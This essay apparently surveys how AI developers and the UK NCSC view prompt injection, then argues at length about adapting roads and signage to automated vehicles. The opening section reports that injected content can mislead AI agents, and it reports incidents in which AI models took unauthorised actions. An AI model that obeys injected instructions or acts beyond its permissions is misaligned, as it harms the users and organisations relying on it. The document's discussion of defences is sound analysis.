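None of the four organisations with the most prominent published positions claims to have eliminated prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Its March 2026 statement focuses on limiting the damage. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human worker would, but adds that using one will not always be feasible or affordable.

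When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and considered even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk. Its stated aim is for agents to handle valuable tasks without significant danger from injections. Its later models did so well in browser tests that The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The zero attack success rate behind that headline depended on the extra safeguards of auto mode.

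In Parker's December 2025 article, Google calls prompt injection an "open challenge" and does not predict whether anyone will solve it. The company aims to make attacks difficult and costly by combining fixed rules with models and detectors.

The NCSC is the most doubtful. David C wrote in the same month that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. The NCSC told organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model, and to give each agent access only to what its task requires. The agency has not yet published formal guidance.

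The SPIDES result is compatible with all these positions because the system restricts what a deceived model can do without making the model harder to deceive. OpenAI has said that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees "challenging". SPIDES offers a firm guarantee for a defined set of actions if site owners label their pages correctly and users refuse the requests they should.

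## Arguments for and against adapting environments to machines

A town that adds no hidden codes to its streets never has to sign them, check them or keep them up to date. The argument for leaving them out has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines come to rely on whatever people add for them.
2. People can falsify these additions, which can also go out of date or stop working.
3. People cannot easily notice errors in markings made for machines.
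4. Each addition therefore creates a risk, and some of the people who bear it never chose it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion isn't enough to decide whether to add a marking, because a marking that creates one risk may remove a larger one.

### Reliance on markings

Cars already rely on road markings, most of them painted for human drivers. Lane-keeping assistance steers a car back when it drifts towards a line. In the US, 1.4% of model year 2015 vehicles had it, compared with 86.3% of model year 2023 vehicles, according to figures cited in *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). An EU regulation that came into full force in July 2024 requires it in new vehicles (European Commission, *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework*, 2026). In Euro NCAP's *Cars of the future need "Readable" roads now*, John Dawson calls lane markings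 "the 'rails' for self-steering vehicles" and wants major roads to meet the safety standards of railways and aviation.

Drivers rely on the car to alert them when it can no longer detect the lane lines. Yang's team studied 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. The team compared the lane status on the dashboard with the confidence of a separate camera system and the force the driver applied to the steering wheel. Because nobody knew for certain when the lines were hard to detect, the team used a statistical model to estimate this from the pattern of agreement among the three signals.

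By this estimate, the dashboard reported a problem in only 47% of the seconds when the lines were hard to detect. When the separate system had low confidence while the dashboard reported no problem and the driver was not in control, the car's position in its lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed. The 47% figure is rough because the model assumes that the signals make errors independently, and heavy rain could affect both camera systems at once.

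The best reply to the first premise is that engineers can choose how much a machine relies on a marking. Caltrans describes radio messages from traffic lights as a supplement to the car's own recognition of the lights, so a car could lose the message and still detect the light. Many machines also work without special markings. Texas's 2025 edition of the US traffic manual notes that partly automated cars already operate on roads as they are. But a machine that relies less on an addition may benefit less from it. When researchers trained the NavMapFusion model to cope with wrong maps, it gained less from correct ones.

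### Ordinary surroundings also mislead machines

Leaving a place unadapted does not make it safe, because machines can fail there even when nobody attacks them. Vice's *Cities Will Have to Be Redesigned to Confuse Invading Robots* describes one such failure, a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from a bright sky. It also reports that robotics researcher John Rogers's robots could barely navigate corridors lined with rubber, which absorbed their laser light, and that they mistook mirrors for openings into other rooms.

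Researchers have fooled cars with printed signs alone, so an attacker doesn't need a hidden code. A digitally signed code can make forgery harder, but only if cars stop responding to signs that lack one.

The second premise is more convincing as a point about scale. Painted markings wear out street by street, but a faulty update or a stolen signing key could make every tag in a town unreliable on the same day.

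### What clearer lines prevent

The best measurements of the benefits concern ordinary road markings, which people can see too. In *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024) used an Austrian test track with a rain simulator and a bright lamp to compare flat markings with markings whose raised structure lets water drain away. The table shows how often open-source driver-assistance software detected each kind.

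| Conditions | Flat lines | Structured lines |
|---|---|---|
| Night, dry | 87% | 84% |
| Dusk, glare, dry | 81% | 77% |
| Day, rain | 71% | 81% |
| Dusk, glare and rain | 53% | 39% |
| Night, glare, wet road | 56% | 87% |

The software detected structured lines more often than flat ones in two of the three wet tests. In the daytime test, it had detected the flat lines more often on the dry approach, 88% of the time against 76%, but the rain reversed that order. At night it already detected the structured lines more often on the dry approach, so drainage explains only part of the gap. When rain combined with glare at dusk, it failed to detect either kind. The test covered one program at low speeds, and two of the four authors work for a supplier of road markings.

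The team also measured contrast as (*M* − *R*)/(*M* + *R*), where *M* is the brightness of the marking and *R* that of the road beside it. Zero means the two are equally bright. Contrast was below 0.1 in every wet test, but the team found no minimum contrast that the software needed, because the software also uses edges and other features of the road. A road agency therefore can't tell from a line's contrast whether cars will detect it.

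Suppliers argue that better road markings help everyone. Swarco, one supplier, tested eight types of marking with cameras and lidar in 24 simulated weather conditions. According to Neumann, in *Readable roads for self-driving cars*, people could read every marking the cameras could, as well as some the cameras missed. The industry's "150 x 150" formula calls for lines that are 150 millimetres wide, about the 6 inches advised in the US, and that meet a minimum brightness under headlights. Harald Mosböck, a Swarco vice president, says road authorities and carmakers always ask first who will pay.

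A study for the European Commission only partly supports the suppliers. Babic, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *Study on common specifications for road markings and road signs*, concluded that markings good enough for people are generally good enough for cars whose drivers must stay attentive, but that cars with more automation would need changes to maintenance, standards and, to some extent, road design. They tentatively found that common standards for markings could improve safety, but called the size of the effect "highly disputable".

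### Errors that people cannot see

The third premise applies to hidden codes but barely to wider or better-drained road lines. Drivers can see when a line has worn away, and repairing it helps them as well as their cars.

Defenders of hidden codes can reply that machines could inspect markings for people. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) presents an open dataset and software for judging lane markings from geotagged phone videos. The researchers had no human ratings to check the results against, so they relied on comparisons. A similar survey could cover hidden tags if the vehicles had suitable readers.

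The collapsed bridge in Hickory suggests that inspection only helps if somebody acts on the result. Cars also may not report what they fail to detect, since many of the dashboards in Yang's study did not show these failures even to the driver.

### Confinement as a safety measure

The philosopher Scott Robbins sees prepared environments as a way to protect people from machines. In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Robbins (2019) argues that enveloping, which Floridi used to explain why machines succeed, is what makes them acceptable. People often cannot find out how a neural network reached a decision, but Robbins thinks they can still use the network responsibly if they know its training data, inputs, function, possible outputs and the boundaries within which it works.

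One of Robbins's examples is software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and gives the operator only a yes or no. He reasons that if it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without the software. This assumes that the operator listens as carefully as before, which the first premise gives some reason to doubt.

Robbins treats driverless cars as the hard case because they can encounter almost anything and their errors can kill. A fully prepared road would have signs that transmit to the cars, which would help when mud or fog hid a stop sign. It would also exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and the cars could never leave it. Robbins thinks that if such an environment is too difficult to build, introducing the cars is unethical.

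Companies have not accepted that conclusion, and thousands of robotaxis now share streets with people. But the companies do keep their cars within an operational design domain, meaning the places, weather and times of day for which a system is designed. Waymo did this when it paused service during a November storm. Such limits are a partial form of the confinement Robbins wants.

Robbins's argument supports confining machines more than it supports radio tags. A warehouse is safer because it keeps robots in and untrained people out. A tag on an open street keeps nobody out and gives the car one more input that could be wrong, so someone could accept his case for confinement and still oppose the tag.

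Robbins also warns that an envelope can be unethical, and two examples clearly show people bearing a risk that others chose. If public money goes into roads for driverless cars, people who cannot afford one may be left with crumbling roads. If people must carry a sensor for machines to detect them, anyone who refuses one for privacy's sake goes undetected.

Floridi raised a broader worry in an interview with Maciej Chojnowski. He said that people are malleable and like to follow, and that shaping the world around rigid machines exposes this weakness. "Is that really the world in which we want to live?" he asked. His main example was years of automated recommendations, not a physical change such as a new road sign. But adapting a building to machines can also remove obstacles for people. IEEE Spectrum points out that the ramps and door handles that would help a hospital robot would also help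 elderly and disabled people.

### Who is responsible for a marking

Carmakers in the EU must fit systems that read lane lines, but EU law sets no common standard for how readable those lines must be. Article 6c of the EU's road infrastructure rules, *Directive 2008/96/EC*, was added by *Directive (EU) 2019/1936* and requires governments to "pay specific attention" to whether drivers and assistance systems can read and detect markings and signs. The article allows but does not require the Commission to set common specifications. The infrastructure measures the Commission announced in February 2026 include guidance on safer road design but no common specifications for markings.

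The Commission does enforce the duty to pay attention to the readability of road signs and markings. In October 2025 it sent Romania a formal notice, partly because Romanian law did not properly include this rule, according to Mediafax's *EC asks Romania and France to correctly transpose EU rules* (2025). The cases it opened in 2026 concern a different duty under the same directive. ETSC's *Commission opens infringement procedures against Belgium, France and Portugal* (2026) reports that the three countries had failed to complete or submit safety assessments of their main roads.

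The US rules are looser. The current federal traffic manual took effect on 18 January 2024 (Federal Highway Administration, 2023). Its part on automated vehicles is optional, and the Texas edition of that part sets no maintenance levels or standards for digital infrastructure. The rule that hidden codes must be invisible to drivers doesn't require anyone to check that the codes are correct.

Cybersecurity rules address only part of the problem. The European Commission warns that attacks on connected vehicles could cause crashes or disable safety systems, and it expects the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to help. But a thief who moves a sign, or a council that forgets to update a tag, can mislead a machine without breaking into any computer. The Commission also reports that local road authorities often lack qualified staff and that many countries have no dedicated road safety budget, so the authorities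 best placed to check tags may not have the staff to do it.

### Two towns

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two towns each have 1,000 speed-limit signs, and that 500 automated cars pass every sign each day. The cars' cameras misread one sign in 100. One town cleans and repaints its signs, which cuts the error rate to one in 200. The other town instead adds a hidden radio tag to each sign, but one tag still holds an old limit.

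| Town | Wrong readings per day | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Repainted signs | 2,500 | Two or three at each sign |
| Tags, if cars trust them alone | 500 | All at one sign |

The tagged town has a fifth as many errors as the repainted town, which is a strong argument for tags. But suppose the wrong tag is outside a school where the council has lowered the limit from 50 km/h to 30. Every automated car that passes the school follows the old limit, while the sign parents see shows the new one. In the repainted town, cars misread the school's sign only two or three times a day.

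The tagged town can do much better if its cars compare each tag with the printed sign. The cars' cameras will disagree with a correct tag about five times a day, but with the wrong tag at the school about 495 times. If the cars report disagreements and the council reads the reports, the town could find the error on the first day. This largely answers the third premise, but it works only while the printed signs stay readable. If the council pays for the tags by neglecting the signs, it loses this check, and people in older cars lose their only way to know the limit.

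Tags have other advantages. A car can read a tag when snow covers the sign, a problem that repainting doesn't solve. If every genuine sign in town has a digitally signed tag, a printed forgery without one looks suspicious, but so does a genuine sign with a broken tag.

A bad update could disable all 1,000 tags at once. If the cars fall back on their cameras, they will misread twice as many signs as the cars in the repainted town do. If they stop and wait for help, they could block the streets, as robotaxis did in San Francisco.

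A council that can afford only one of these projects should repaint. Repainting benefits every road user, including those without a new car, and residents can see when it needs redoing. Tags make sense as a second step where fog or snow often hides the signs and the council has the staff to maintain both.
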